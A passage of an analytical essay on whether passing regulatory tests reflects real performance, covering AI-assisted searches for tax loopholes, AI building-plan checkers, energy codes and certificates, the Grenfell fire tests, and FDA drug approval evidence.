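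The imaginary worlds are a partial check on this, because the model can't have read about them. It still found 52% of their loopholes, so memory can't explain all of its success. But in those worlds, training did worse than writing many plans at once, which found 61%. Liu and colleagues think this is because each imaginary world has one concentrated weakness, so a method that keeps adapting after each fix has less to gain. The best version of the model trained only on real rules beat direct training by more than 15 points on both invented sets, which suggests it had learned a general skill and was perhaps also recalling some history.

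### Judging purpose over form

Banning one version of a tax trick encourages people to find another, so legislatures and courts have long used broader rules that look at what a transaction does. In the United States, the main one is the *economic substance doctrine*, which judges developed and Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. If the transaction fails this test, the penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. A lawyer's favourable opinion is no defence, so for these transactions taxpayers are largely safe from penalties only if their tax position is right.

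Many other countries have a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an abusive arrangement even if the arrangement satisfies every specific provision. Canada has had one since 1988 and the United Kingdom since 2013. The British rule applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action, a standard that is deliberately hard for the tax authority to prove.

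Such rules work only when a court can tell what the legislature wanted. In *Summa Holdings*, a case that Blair-Stanek and colleagues discuss, business owners combined a tax break for exporters with a tax-free retirement account. The IRS argued that the arrangement was really something else, but the appeals court upheld it because Congress had explicitly enacted both provisions. Congress almost certainly hadn't considered their combined effect, but the court wouldn't infer a purpose that the text didn't state.

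Critics of broad standards usually object that people should be able to work out their tax before they act. A company with a real business reason for an unusual deal may give up a tax break it deserves, or pay a lawyer to guess how a judge will see it. The IRS has added to this uncertainty since 2010 by refusing to rule in advance on whether a transaction satisfies the economic substance doctrine. Broad standards also give officials discretion, which they may use unevenly.

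Defenders reply that exact rules give the most useful certainty to people who are looking for the edge. A company that would do a deal even without the tax saving has little to fear from a question about its purpose, while one whose deal makes sense only after tax has a lot to fear. Nor do exact rules stay clear for long if the legislature has to add an exception for every scheme. I find this reply persuasive for

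 large deals built around a tax saving, and weaker for small firms that can't afford an opinion on an ordinary reorganisation. The British compromise, in which detailed rules do most of the work and a broad one catches only the extreme cases, limits the harm to both.

Machine learning can also help predict how courts will apply vague standards. By 2022, Tax Notes (2022) had published machine-learning analyses of cases on the economic substance doctrine and the step transaction doctrine, which lets a court treat a series of steps as one transaction. A company that can forecast how a judge will apply a doctrine can adjust its deal to suit. Whether the adjustment is real depends on which half of the economic substance test it addresses, business purpose or change in economic position. A company can easily suggest a purpose by writing a memo that lists business reasons, but to change its economic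 position it must take on an actual chance of profit or loss. Courts that give more weight to the economic change will therefore be harder to game.

Tax authorities can also require people to report suspicious arrangements. In the United States, taxpayers must report *listed transactions*, which the IRS has identified as abusive, and *transactions of interest*, which it suspects may be abusive but hasn't yet judged. Other categories depend on how an adviser sold the scheme, such as under a promise of confidentiality or with a refund if the IRS wins. The United Kingdom has required disclosure of certain schemes since 2004, and a 2018 European Union directive covers many cross-border arrangements. In the earlier example, disclosure cut the value of a weak position from $910,000 to $550,000 without any change in the law or the penalty.

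AI could weaken the reporting categories that depend on how a scheme is sold. A company that finds a scheme with its own software has no outside promoter to demand secrecy or offer a refund. Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed in 2022 requiring taxpayers to report any strategy found with AI tools that aren't available to the public. They exempted public tools so that ordinary legal research wouldn't count. But the first apparently new scheme they saw from a language model came from o1-preview, which the public could use, so their proposal wouldn't have required anyone to report it. They think other reporting rules probably would have.

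### Searching before the taxpayers do

Blair-Stanek and colleagues' larger proposal is for the government to run the search itself. Their imagined software, Shelter Check, would search a draft law, regulation or judgment for ways to combine it with existing law to avoid tax. The drafters could then close the gap before anyone used it.

A government checking a draft law for loopholes has much less to search than an accounting firm looking through all existing law. Suppose there are 100,000 legal authorities and each scheme combines two. A new authority adds 100,000 pairs to check, compared with almost 5 billion among the existing ones. However, checking drafts does nothing about the loopholes already in the law.

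A 1974 IRS ruling is an example of what such a check might find. It assigned certain shares a recorded cost of zero, which normally means more tax when the owner sells. The accounting firm PwC later combined it with another provision to argue that American companies could bring home foreign profits tax-free. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006. A search in 1974 might have found the combination, and one extra sentence limiting the ruling would have prevented it.

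Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a small working version of this search. They translated selected tax and company laws into code and had a program generate thousands of plans for a multinational to set up subsidiaries in several countries. All the plans they compared involved the same business, so a well-designed tax system should have left them with roughly equal profits after tax. Instead, profits fell in sharp steps from one group of plans to the next, which pointed to distinct avoidance schemes. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions about 2.9 times per plan, against 0.6 times or less in the other groups. This pattern led the researchers to a notorious scheme that multinationals had used from about 2000 to 2020.

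Fratrič and colleagues knew about the scheme beforehand and chose the laws accordingly, so the test doesn't show that the program could find an unknown scheme. The method's advantage is that it looks for cases where equivalent business is taxed differently, and doesn't need a list of past abuses. The main difficulty is translating the rules into code. People had to do most of this, and the language models the team tried were unreliable at it. The researchers hope that with enough computing power, anyone could publicly test every new law.

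The errors of the 2025 models would be a nuisance to a government but wouldn't necessarily make the models useless. Blair-Stanek and colleagues argued from the start that missing a scheme is worse than raising a false alarm, because tax lawyers are good at rejecting schemes that don't work and bad at imagining new ones. If a search produced 1,000 candidates and a lawyer needed nine hours for each at $1,000 an hour, the review would cost $9 million. A large tax agency could afford that, but it would also need people who can run the software properly. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the IRS already uses AI in hundreds of ways and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

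Publishing the results is riskier. A public database of loopholes would let voters and researchers press for fixes, but tax advisers could also use it to exploit the loopholes until they were closed. The IRS can require taxpayers to report a scheme much sooner than Congress can rewrite the provision behind it, so the IRS could require reporting first and publish the details later. Each fix is also new legal text, which somebody would have to check against the other 100,000 authorities before it took effect.

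## Do buildings that pass the code perform as the code intends?

Unlike a tax return, a building can be tested in use. People live in buildings for decades and most homes have energy meters, so researchers can check whether buildings that pass a code do what its writers intended.

Energy codes usually offer two ways to comply. The *prescriptive* route requires each part of the building to meet its own minimum, such as a thickness of roof insulation. The *performance* route requires the designer to model the whole building in software and show that its predicted energy use is below a limit. This second route lets a builder make up for a less efficient part with a more efficient one.

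Suppose the code allows a house 100 units of energy a year, and the software predicts that a design will use 108. The builder could add insulation, fit a water heater that uses 8 units less, or enter a lower figure for air leakage. Any of these would bring the prediction down to 100. The insulation may last as long as the house, but the saving from the heater ends if a later owner replaces it with a cheap one. The lower leakage figure reflects a real saving only if the crew builds the house that tightly, which nobody knows at the design stage.

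The prescriptive route leaves less room for optimistic modelling, but it rewards only what is on the list. Insulation with gaps around the pipes can have the same label as insulation that fits properly. A builder who spends money on a part that the list omits gains nothing toward approval.

### What automatic plan checkers read

Reviewers start with drawings and documents. After the fires of January 2025, Los Angeles County and the City of Los Angeles began offering owners an AI pre-check of their rebuilding plans. The software, from the Sydney company Archistar, checks PDF drawings against the rules clause by clause. LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026) lists smoke alarms, stairs, window glazing and room sizes among the things it can check. The software does not yet cover structural calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans.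 A design could therefore get a clean report before anyone has checked whether the house will stand up or how much energy it will use. The software also can't check from drawings whether the crew later installed the alarms.

With instant feedback, owners can easily design right up to some limits. For example, a "like-for-like" rebuild may exceed the old house's height and footprint by up to 10%, so an owner can aim for 9.9%. That is legal and probably harmless, since the limit allows it.

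Los Angeles has published little about results. When its pilot opened, LA County (2025) warned that a report could take up to 10 business days. The county describes a public dashboard that counts registered users and submitted plans, which measure only how much the tool is used. In its sales slides, Archistar promises to cut a 12-month process to two months or less.

In 2025, Seattle ran a more informative trial of a similar tool, CivCheck, which uses AI to extract information from the documents and then applies fixed rules to it. The city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes two tests. In the first, the tool checked 29 old applications for missing or incomplete documents. City staff had given 90 reasons for sending these applications back, and 55 were of kinds the tool was set up to find. It found 48 of them, which is 87% of the 55 but only 53% of all 90.

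In the second test, the tool checked the designs of 57 homes against parts of the zoning and building codes. It agreed with the city's reviewers on 91.7% of the checks. In 6.4% it passed something that a reviewer wanted corrected, and in 1.9% it flagged something that the reviewer accepted. As with the drug forecasts, the overall figure can make the tool look better than it is, because a typical plan should pass most checks. If reviewers wanted corrections on 10% of the checks, the tool missed 64% of those problems, or 32% if they wanted corrections on 20%.

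Seattle also listed the most common errors, and fixing some would affect a building more than fixing others. Of 18 sampled applications, eight had faults with smoke alarms and eight had faults with carbon monoxide alarms. If a warning leads the builder to add an alarm to the plan and then install it, the house becomes safer. But many completeness checks concern font size, signatures, or whether a drawing has a north arrow. Correcting those errors makes the plans easier to review without changing the house.

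Seattle also expects to save the most time on completeness checks, and it recommended limiting the next pilot to them. It estimates that pre-screening would have cut the median time to get through the first stage from 54.5 days to 29, or to 8 if software could do every check. No applicant used the tool in the trial, so these figures assume that applicants would have fixed everything it found. Partial coverage limits the savings because, as City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026) explains, one missed correction can still send an application back for another round.

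The trial also showed why a strict checker can be wrong. The tool asked for a land survey on four projects where staff had waived it. One was on a steep site, which normally needs a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. Staff also worried that checklists might lead reviewers to look only at the listed items, which would leave applicants little reason to take care over anything else.

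The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *City earns national AI 50 award for innovative permit review technology* (2026) gives average results from real applicants, taken from a report by CivCheck's owner, Clariti.

| | Without CivCheck | With CivCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Permits compared | 17 | 19 |
| Review cycles | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Corrections | 23.5 | 7.7 |
| Days to a decision | 73 | 32.5 |

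The differences are large, but the samples are tiny, and the applicants who tried the tool first may have been better organised anyway. Honolulu made the pre-check compulsory for eligible residential permits in September 2026, so new applicants who use it can no longer be compared with new applicants who skip it. Researchers can still compare results from before and after the change, but the city replaced its whole permitting system at around the same time.

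Fewer corrections could mean better houses, tidier drawings, or problems that reviewers no longer notice. Honolulu's planning director said in Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) that the AI may miss less clear-cut issues, such as unusual site conditions. Denver hopes a $4.6 million contract will raise the share of applications that pass the first round from about 37% to 80%. A higher pass rate alone won't show that the buildings are better. Site inspection results and later defects in the finished buildings would be stronger evidence.

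### Energy codes and energy bills

California adopted energy codes for new buildings in 1978, and its energy commission predicted that they would cut energy use in typical buildings by at least 80%. The commission expected the codes to add about $8,000 to the cost of a detached house in Sacramento, roughly a tenth of the state's median home price in 1980.

*How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Really Save?* (Levinson, 2014) found no evidence, by any of three methods, that California's codes had reduced electricity use. New homes in the state now use more electricity than old ones, but they are also larger, have more occupants and stand in hotter places. Levinson tried to allow for these differences. He compared homes of different ages using about 16,000 household survey responses, adjusting for the building, the weather and the occupants. He tested whether electricity use rose less in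 hot months in newer homes. He also checked whether the gap between old and new homes was wider in California than in states with weaker codes.

Energy Innovation (2015), a policy research group, objected that the analysis left out natural gas, the most common energy source in Californian buildings. The final version included gas and showed that homes built after 1990 used 10–15% less electricity and 25% less gas than similar homes built before 1978, according to the American Economic Association's *Have green building codes succeeded in saving energy?* (2016). But the improvement was not significantly larger than in other states, so the codes may not have caused much of it. Levinson (2016) concluded in *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Save?* that the savings fell well short of the projections.

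*Residential building codes do save energy* found a more favourable result in the hourly electricity use of 158,112 Californian houses. Those built in 1980–82 used 13% less electricity for cooling than those built in 1975–77, close to the saving engineers had projected. The two findings can both be true, because if cooling accounts for a fifth of a home's electricity, a 13% saving on cooling is only 2.6% of the total, which a survey could easily miss. Houses built just a few years apart are also likely to differ less in other ways than old and new homes in general.

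Grant Jacobsen and Matthew Kotchen made a similar comparison after Florida changed its code in 2002, using energy bills from Gainesville homes built in the three years before the change and the three years after it. Levinson suspected that the newer homes were saving energy only because they were new, and predicted that the difference would vanish within ten years. Kotchen (2015) tested this prediction on the same 2,239 homes in *Do Building Energy Codes Have a Lasting Effect on Energy Consumption?*

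| Difference in homes built after the change | First study, 2004–2006 | All data, 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −4.3% | −0.05% |
| Natural gas | −6.7% | −13.5% |
| Both combined | −5.1% | −5.1% |

Levinson was right about electricity, but the gas saving had doubled, and the total saving still met or exceeded the forecast. Florida's code lets builders choose how to reach a required overall score, so there was no reason to expect electricity and gas use to fall equally. Anyone who measured only electricity would have concluded that the code had failed.

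Energy codes still seem to save some energy, sometimes as much as engineers expect, but California's promise of 80% was far too optimistic. A shortfall isn't evidence of gaming, because people may run the air conditioning more when it costs less, and owners of older homes may add insulation even when no code requires it. Levinson also cites earlier research that found homes had less insulation than the codes required, which is a failure of enforcement.

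Sometimes the energy model is wrong. Levinson describes a Michigan programme in which insulated and draught-proofed homes saved only about a third of the energy that auditors had predicted. In Britain, *The over-prediction of energy use by EPCs in Great Britain* (Few and colleagues, 2023) compared the energy certificates of 1,374 gas-heated homes with their metered energy use. Homes with a C grade used 8% less than their certificates predicted, and homes with an F or G used 48% less. Suppose an upgrade from F to C cuts a home's predicted energy use from 500 units to 200. If the home is typical of its grade before and after, its actual use falls from 260 to 184, about a quarter of the predicted saving. This error doesn't look like gaming, because no owner of a draughty house would want a certificate that exaggerates its energy use.

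### Certificates just inside a better grade

Irish homes also have energy certificates, which grade them on modelled energy use. A home just under 150 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year gets a B3, and one just over gets a C1. The difference in energy is trivial, but a buyer who sees only the letter may pay more for the B. In *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values* (2018), Collins and Curtis found more certificates than expected just on the better side of such boundaries.

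To measure bunching, researchers fit a smooth curve to the number of homes at each score, leaving out the scores near a boundary, and use it to estimate how many homes would be there without bunching. If the curve predicts 1,000 homes on each side of the boundary but there are 1,300 on the better side and 700 on the worse one, about 300 homes have probably crossed it. A smooth mix of houses would not produce a jump exactly at the 150 boundary, so the grades must be influencing what somebody does.

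But the jump doesn't show who is responding or how. An owner who learns that the house scores 153 might insulate the hot-water tank, which is a small but real improvement, or an assessor might game the score by rounding a doubtful measurement in the client's favour. An owner whose house just misses a grade also has a good reason to look for missing paperwork, because the Irish method uses a default value, often a pessimistic one, when an assessor has no documents for a wall or window. The new score may be more accurate for that house, but owners far from a boundary don't bother to look, so certificates become harder to compare across houses.

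Meter readings could help show whether the homes that crossed the line were really improved or only had their paperwork changed, because only real improvements should lower their energy use. A lack of bunching at the line wouldn't prove that assessors were honest, because taking 10 units off every score would shift the whole curve without leaving a jump.

### The Grenfell Tower fire tests

Grenfell Tower was a block of flats in London that burned in June 2017, killing 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered it in combustible insulation and cladding. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold these materials. No AI was involved, but the case shows what companies may do when they know a test in advance and a good result sells the product.

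A large-scale fire test called BS 8414 was one way to justify combustible insulation on a tall building in England. A laboratory builds a section of wall several storeys high, lights a fire at its base and measures the temperature further up. The test is a performance route because a wall can contain combustible material and still pass. The result applies only to the complete wall tested, so it may not apply if the cladding changes.

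Celotex made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. In early 2014, a wall built with that insulation failed its first fire test. Celotex added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points for the second test, and the wall passed. Adding the boards would have been legitimate if Celotex had told customers that the wall needed them, but the test report and the marketing left them out. The inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, the former government laboratory that ran the test, was complicit.

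Kingspan, whose insulation was on a small part of the tower, passed a test in 2005 and used the result for years to sell its product for tall buildings in general. After the test, it changed how it made the insulation, and walls containing the newer version did very badly in tests in 2007 and 2008. Kingspan did not withdraw the 2005 result until 2020.

The cladding panels on Grenfell Tower were the main reason the fire spread so fast. They had a polyethylene core between two thin sheets of aluminium, and their maker, Arconic, sold them either as flat sheets for riveting or, as at Grenfell, folded into hanging trays called cassettes. Arconic knew from tests in 2004 and 2005 that the cassettes burned far more dangerously than the flat sheets. The British Board of Agrément, a private body that certifies building products, issued a certificate in 2008 that didn't warn about the difference. The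 inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger, and criticised the certifier for failing to press for information and for accepting wording that suited its customers. Arconic denies misleading anyone. Kingspan admits past failings but says its insulation did not cause the fire.

The rules allowed much of what companies did alongside this dishonesty. A company could choose a cladding that protected its insulation during the test, keep redesigning the wall until it passed, and leave its failures unpublished. If a poor design has a 20% chance of passing by luck, five attempts give it a 67% chance of passing at least once, even if nobody lies. The deception began when companies hid what they had tested, or claimed that a result covered products and walls it didn't.

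In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats in England over 18 metres tall. For those walls, this largely replaced the performance route with a prescriptive rule that a clever test set-up can't satisfy. In 2022 it banned panels like Grenfell's from new buildings of any height. The 2018 ban excludes some combustible walls that might have been safe, but I think that is reasonable when a mistake can kill so many people. The inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a new construction regulator the full testing history of any product it certifies. That would address the part of the problem that the rules allow, because a regulator who sees that a product passed after four failures can judge it differently from one that passed at the first attempt.

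### Ratings from the meter

For energy, an approver can wait for a building's bills instead of relying on the model. NABERS, an Australian scheme that began with offices in the late 1990s, gives buildings up to six stars based on their energy use over 12 months, adjusted for factors such as climate and hours of use. Before construction, a developer can sign an agreement to reach a particular rating, but the building earns it only once people are using it. Since 2010, owners of large Australian offices have generally had to disclose a rating when they sell or lease them.

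Under NABERS, a developer still models the building, but the forecast now has to predict the energy it will actually use. An optimistic assumption about air leaks makes the building more likely to miss its promised rating. Developers also have a reason to fix faults that no drawing shows, such as heating and cooling that run at the same time. NABERS says that its customers cut their energy use by 30–40% on average over ten years. Not all of that is due to the scheme, because owners who repeatedly get ratings are probably keener than most to save energy, and lighting and equipment improved everywhere over that time. Britain adopted a version for offices in 2020, but it is voluntary there.

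Owners can still game a metered rating. They could overstate the opening hours to get a more generous adjustment, or save energy by giving the occupants too little fresh air, which is why NABERS has a separate rating for the indoor environment. The usual office rating also covers only the services that the landlord controls, so it can leave out the energy wasted in a tenant's computer room. And when the first year's bills arrive, the owner can adjust the controls cheaply but can't easily change the building's walls or orientation.

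## Do drugs that pass the approval test help patients?

It is impossible to measure directly how much a drug has helped a patient, because nobody knows how the same patient would have fared without it. Drug regulators therefore ask for *controlled trials*, which compare patients on the new drug with patients on a placebo or another treatment. Patients are usually assigned to these groups at random, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the drug.

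### What the FDA asks for

Before a trial starts, the company specifies how it will analyse the results and names a *primary endpoint*, the measurement that will determine whether the trial succeeded, such as survival or a score on a memory test. To succeed, the drug has to do better than the treatment or placebo it is compared with, by more than luck would easily explain. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of doing so.

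For decades the FDA normally wanted two successful *pivotal* trials, the large ones meant to support approval. A 1997 law let it accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and it increasingly did. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new drugs were most often approved on the basis of one study. In February 2026, two of the agency's top officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one good trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough.

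FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), issued that June, sets out the details but is a non-binding draft. Confirmatory evidence can come from trials in a related disease, from similar drugs, or from research on how the drug works. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the FDA may accept a weaker statistical result when the confirmatory evidence is strong. The draft also warns that the usual statistical threshold may be too loose for a drug that already seemed unlikely to work.

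The next table shows how strongly approval validity, here the share of approved drugs that work, depends on the starting odds. Its figures hold if a good drug passes each trial 80% of the time. In a "tuned" trial, the company's choices have raised a useless drug's chance of passing from 2.5% to 12%.

| Chance that the drug works, before the pivotal trials | One trial | Two trials | One tuned trial | Two tuned trials |
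|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 87% | 98% |
| 10% | 78% | 99% | 43% | 83% |
| 2% | 40% | 95% | 12% | 48% |

Prasad and Makary believe that most modern drugs belong near the top of such a table, because companies now know in detail how a drug acts before they test it on thousands of people. A second trial then adds little, takes years and costs between $30 million and $150 million. Requiring it also screens out some good drugs, since if each has an 80% chance of passing each trial, only 64% pass both.

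Prasad and Makary also point out that a second trial doesn't correct a flaw that both trials share. The table assumes that a useless drug would have to get lucky separately in each trial, but a drug compared with an outdated treatment in both has the same unfair advantage each time. They would rather have reviewers examine one trial closely, and they say the FDA may still ask for two when a drug's mechanism is vague or the endpoint is a surrogate.

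*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the FDA had developed and announced the policy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that Prasad and Makary gave no evidence for the "surge in drug development" they expected. Both men have since left their posts. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that in September the European Medicines Agency's leadership argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". The agency accepts a single trial only if the result is exceptionally compelling.

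Whether approval shows that a drug helps patients depends largely on how well confirmatory evidence can replace a second trial. A trial can show that the drug doesn't work, whereas a company that assembles a file on its drug's mechanism can choose which studies to emphasise. A language model trained on the relevant biology would be good at writing such a file, even for an ineffective drug.

### Where a company can tune a trial

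By the time of a pivotal trial, the company has usually chosen the molecule. It can still improve the product by choosing a better dose or finding the patients the drug helps most. But many of these decisions can also make the drug look better without improving it.

The crudest way to game endpoints is to measure several and report the best. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of success on each of five unrelated endpoints has a 12% chance of success on at least one. In the earlier bluffing example, a rise to 12% was enough to make a useless drug worth testing. Naming the endpoint in advance prevents this, but the company can still choose the endpoint that is easiest to improve.

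The comparison treatment matters just as much. Suppose 50% of patients respond to a new drug, 50% respond to the best existing one, and 35% respond to an older one that doctors have mostly abandoned. A trial against the older drug will accurately show a 15-point advantage, but that result won't help a patient choose between the new drug and the best existing one.

Selecting which patients enter a trial can benefit patients or make the results misleading. If a drug works only in people with a certain mutation, testing it on them and selling it only to them spares everyone else a useless treatment. But some trials begin with a *run-in period*, in which everyone takes the drug and those who can't tolerate it may drop out before the comparison starts. If they do, the trial will understate the side effects for patients taking the drug for the first time.

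Companies can also achieve statistical significance by enrolling more patients. If 52% of patients recover on the drug and 50% on placebo, the difference usually won't be significant in a trial with 500 patients in each group. With 10,000 in each group, the same difference would be highly significant. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA's draft recognises this problem but adds that even a small effect on survival can matter.

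The best public evidence on AI tools for trial design concerns patient selection and sample size. In 2021, researchers at Stanford University and the drug company Genentech published Trial Pathfinder, which uses the health records of 61,094 patients to simulate past lung-cancer trials with different entry rules. Many common rules, such as limits on certain blood tests, had little effect on the results. When the software chose the rules, more than twice as many patients qualified on average, and the hazard ratio (the death rate on the drug divided by the rate on the comparison treatment) fell by an average of 0.05.

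Under the rules the software found, more patients could join the trials and the drugs looked slightly better, which seems good for everybody. But the researchers had set it to look for rules that were both broad and favourable to the drug. A company could set the same kind of software to look only for the most favourable rules.

Unlearn, a San Francisco company, sells a tool that reduces the number of patients a trial needs. A model trained on past patients predicts how each participant would do on placebo, and statisticians adjust the trial's results for those predictions. If the predictions have a correlation of r with actual outcomes, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction of about r², so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by about a quarter. The European Medicines Agency endorsed the method in 2022 for some trials. The method is hard to abuse because patients are still assigned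 to treatment at random. Poor predictions lead to a smaller reduction in trial size, but they don't make a useless drug look effective.

There is much less evidence on software that chooses endpoints or comparisons, and a company that gained an advantage from such software would have little reason to publish. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the FDA asked for comments in 2026 on a pilot of AI in early-phase trials but added no new requirements.

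### Five thousand trials on the public register

If companies often nudged their results over the line, the results should bunch just on the passing side of it, like the Irish energy certificates. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for this in ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register of trials. They collected 12,621 *p-values* for primary outcomes from 4,977 phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as striking as the one observed if the drug makes no difference, and below 5% it conventionally counts as significant. (This 5% covers lucky results in both directions, so it matches the 2.5% chance above.)

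The number of trial results did not spike just past the threshold for statistical significance, though earlier studies had found such spikes in academic journals. In phase 3 trials by smaller companies, however, the number jumped at the threshold and stayed high beyond it, which suggests that some companies had not reported their failures.

Company-sponsored phase 3 trials also succeeded suspiciously often, with 70.6% of results significant, compared with 45.7% in phase 2. In trials by universities, government agencies and other non-commercial sponsors, the share hardly changed, from 34.7% in phase 2 to 34.8% in phase 3.

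An innocent explanation is that companies drop drugs that do badly in phase 2. Suppose 40 out of 100 phase 2 trials have significant results, and companies continue with half of those drugs but only a fifth of the others. Then 20 drugs with significant results and 12 without them go on to phase 3, and the share with significant phase 2 results rises from 40% to 62.5% without any cheating.

To see how much this explains, Adda and colleagues read the protocols of 1,773 phase 2 trials and looked for later phase 3 trials of the same drug in the same disease. They estimated how a drug's chance of continuing to phase 3 depended on its phase 2 result, and used that estimate to predict the share of significant results in phase 3.

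| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 results followed by a phase 3 trial | 25% | 34% |
| Rise in significant results from phase 2 to phase 3 | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Part of the rise that dropping weak drugs explains | 85% | 29% |
| Unexplained rise | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

The large companies were more selective about when to go ahead, which accounted for nearly all of their success. The remaining 3.4 points were not statistically significant. Smaller companies often went ahead after weak results and then reported far more successes than those results predicted. This contrast remained under 56 ways of separating large companies from small ones, although the share that selectivity explained varied from 57% to 101% for large companies and from 19% to 44% for small ones.

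The unexplained 18.4 points don't measure how many trials were doctored. The method assumes that a drug's statistical score will be about the same in phase 3 as in phase 2, but phase 3 trials are usually larger, and testing a real effect on four times as many patients doubles the expected score. Drugs that got lucky in phase 2, however, tend to score lower in phase 3. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies may have more to gain from a flattering result and less reputation to lose, and they recommend watching those companies more closely. P-values also can't reveal an unfair comparison, because it doesn't cause a jump at the threshold.

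### Why trials are harder to game than most submissions

Registering a trial before the first patient joins makes it harder to change the endpoint or hide the result. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) repeated the search for a jump at the 5% threshold with newer data from 4,810 trials. It found a jump in trials registered late, but none in trials registered in advance. The difference remained when comparing trials by the same sponsor, so it doesn't just reflect honest companies registering early. But within a company, the more careful teams may be the ones that register on time.

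A sponsor must name the primary outcome in the public register but needn't post a full analysis plan, and it can edit the entry later, although anyone can look up the old versions. The FDA sees much more. Companies usually send it the protocol and statistical plan before a pivotal trial and meet its staff to discuss them. Afterwards they submit data on individual patients, so the agency's statisticians can rerun the analysis and try others, whereas an insurer reading a doctor's letter has no comparable plans or data to check.

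These checks also make an accurate forecast of the FDA's objections more useful to patients. If software trained on past rejection letters predicts before the trial that the FDA will object to an outdated comparison treatment, the company can run a fairer trial. Doctors will then learn more from an approval of the same drug. After the trial, the same forecast can only help the company defend what it did. The draft guidance pushes companies to address such problems before the trial, since the FDA wants to discuss their evidence by the end of phase 2 at the latest.

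### When the surrogate improves and the patients die

A well-run trial can still measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They widely prescribed several drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing this would save lives. The mechanism made sense, and the extra beats were an easily measured surrogate for the risk of sudden death.

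The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Researchers first gave patients the drugs to find out whose extra beats they suppressed, then randomly assigned those patients to keep taking the drug or switch to a placebo. So the drug had worked, as judged by the surrogate, for everyone in the main comparison. Over an average of ten months, two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5% on placebo (26 of 743 patients) to 8.3% on the drugs (63 of 755).

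The extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart, and removing the sign didn't repair the damage. The drugs could also cause more dangerous rhythms, which a count of extra beats would not reveal. This is the causal failure described at the start, and even complete honesty by the drug companies would not have prevented it. It is also a reason to be cautious about confirmatory evidence based on mechanisms, because most cardiologists had found the mechanism behind these drugs convincing.

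Prasad and Makary give an example of an approved drug that did help patients. The FDA approved imatinib, a leukaemia drug, in 2001 because it restored normal blood counts. Deaths from the disease then fell enough to show up in national statistics. Blood counts were a good surrogate for that drug in that disease, but confirming this required following the patients.

### Cancer drugs with accelerated approval

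Under its *accelerated approval* programme, the FDA accepts this uncertainty so that drugs can reach patients sooner. A drug for a serious condition can go on sale if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then complete a *confirmatory trial* to test whether patients do benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if it fails, the FDA can withdraw approval for that use.

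*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed up these approvals. It concentrated on those granted between 2013 and 2017, so that every company had had at least five years to finish its trial. Of these 46 approvals, each for one drug in one cancer, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 (43%). Trials had shown neither for 19, and seven had no results yet.

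The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine drugs passed the later check without showing either benefit. This was possible because the later check often used a surrogate too. Surrogates were the basis for 60% of all conversions from 2013 to 2023. For example, after an approval based on how much tumours had shrunk, the confirmatory trial might measure how long they took to grow again.

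A drug may extend life even if its trials haven't shown that it does. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which narrows the difference in survival between the groups. In a slow-growing cancer, measuring survival can take many years. Delaying tumour growth can also benefit patients in itself. But OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* reports the researchers' warning that relying on published survival and quality-of-life data could have made the benefits look more common than they were.

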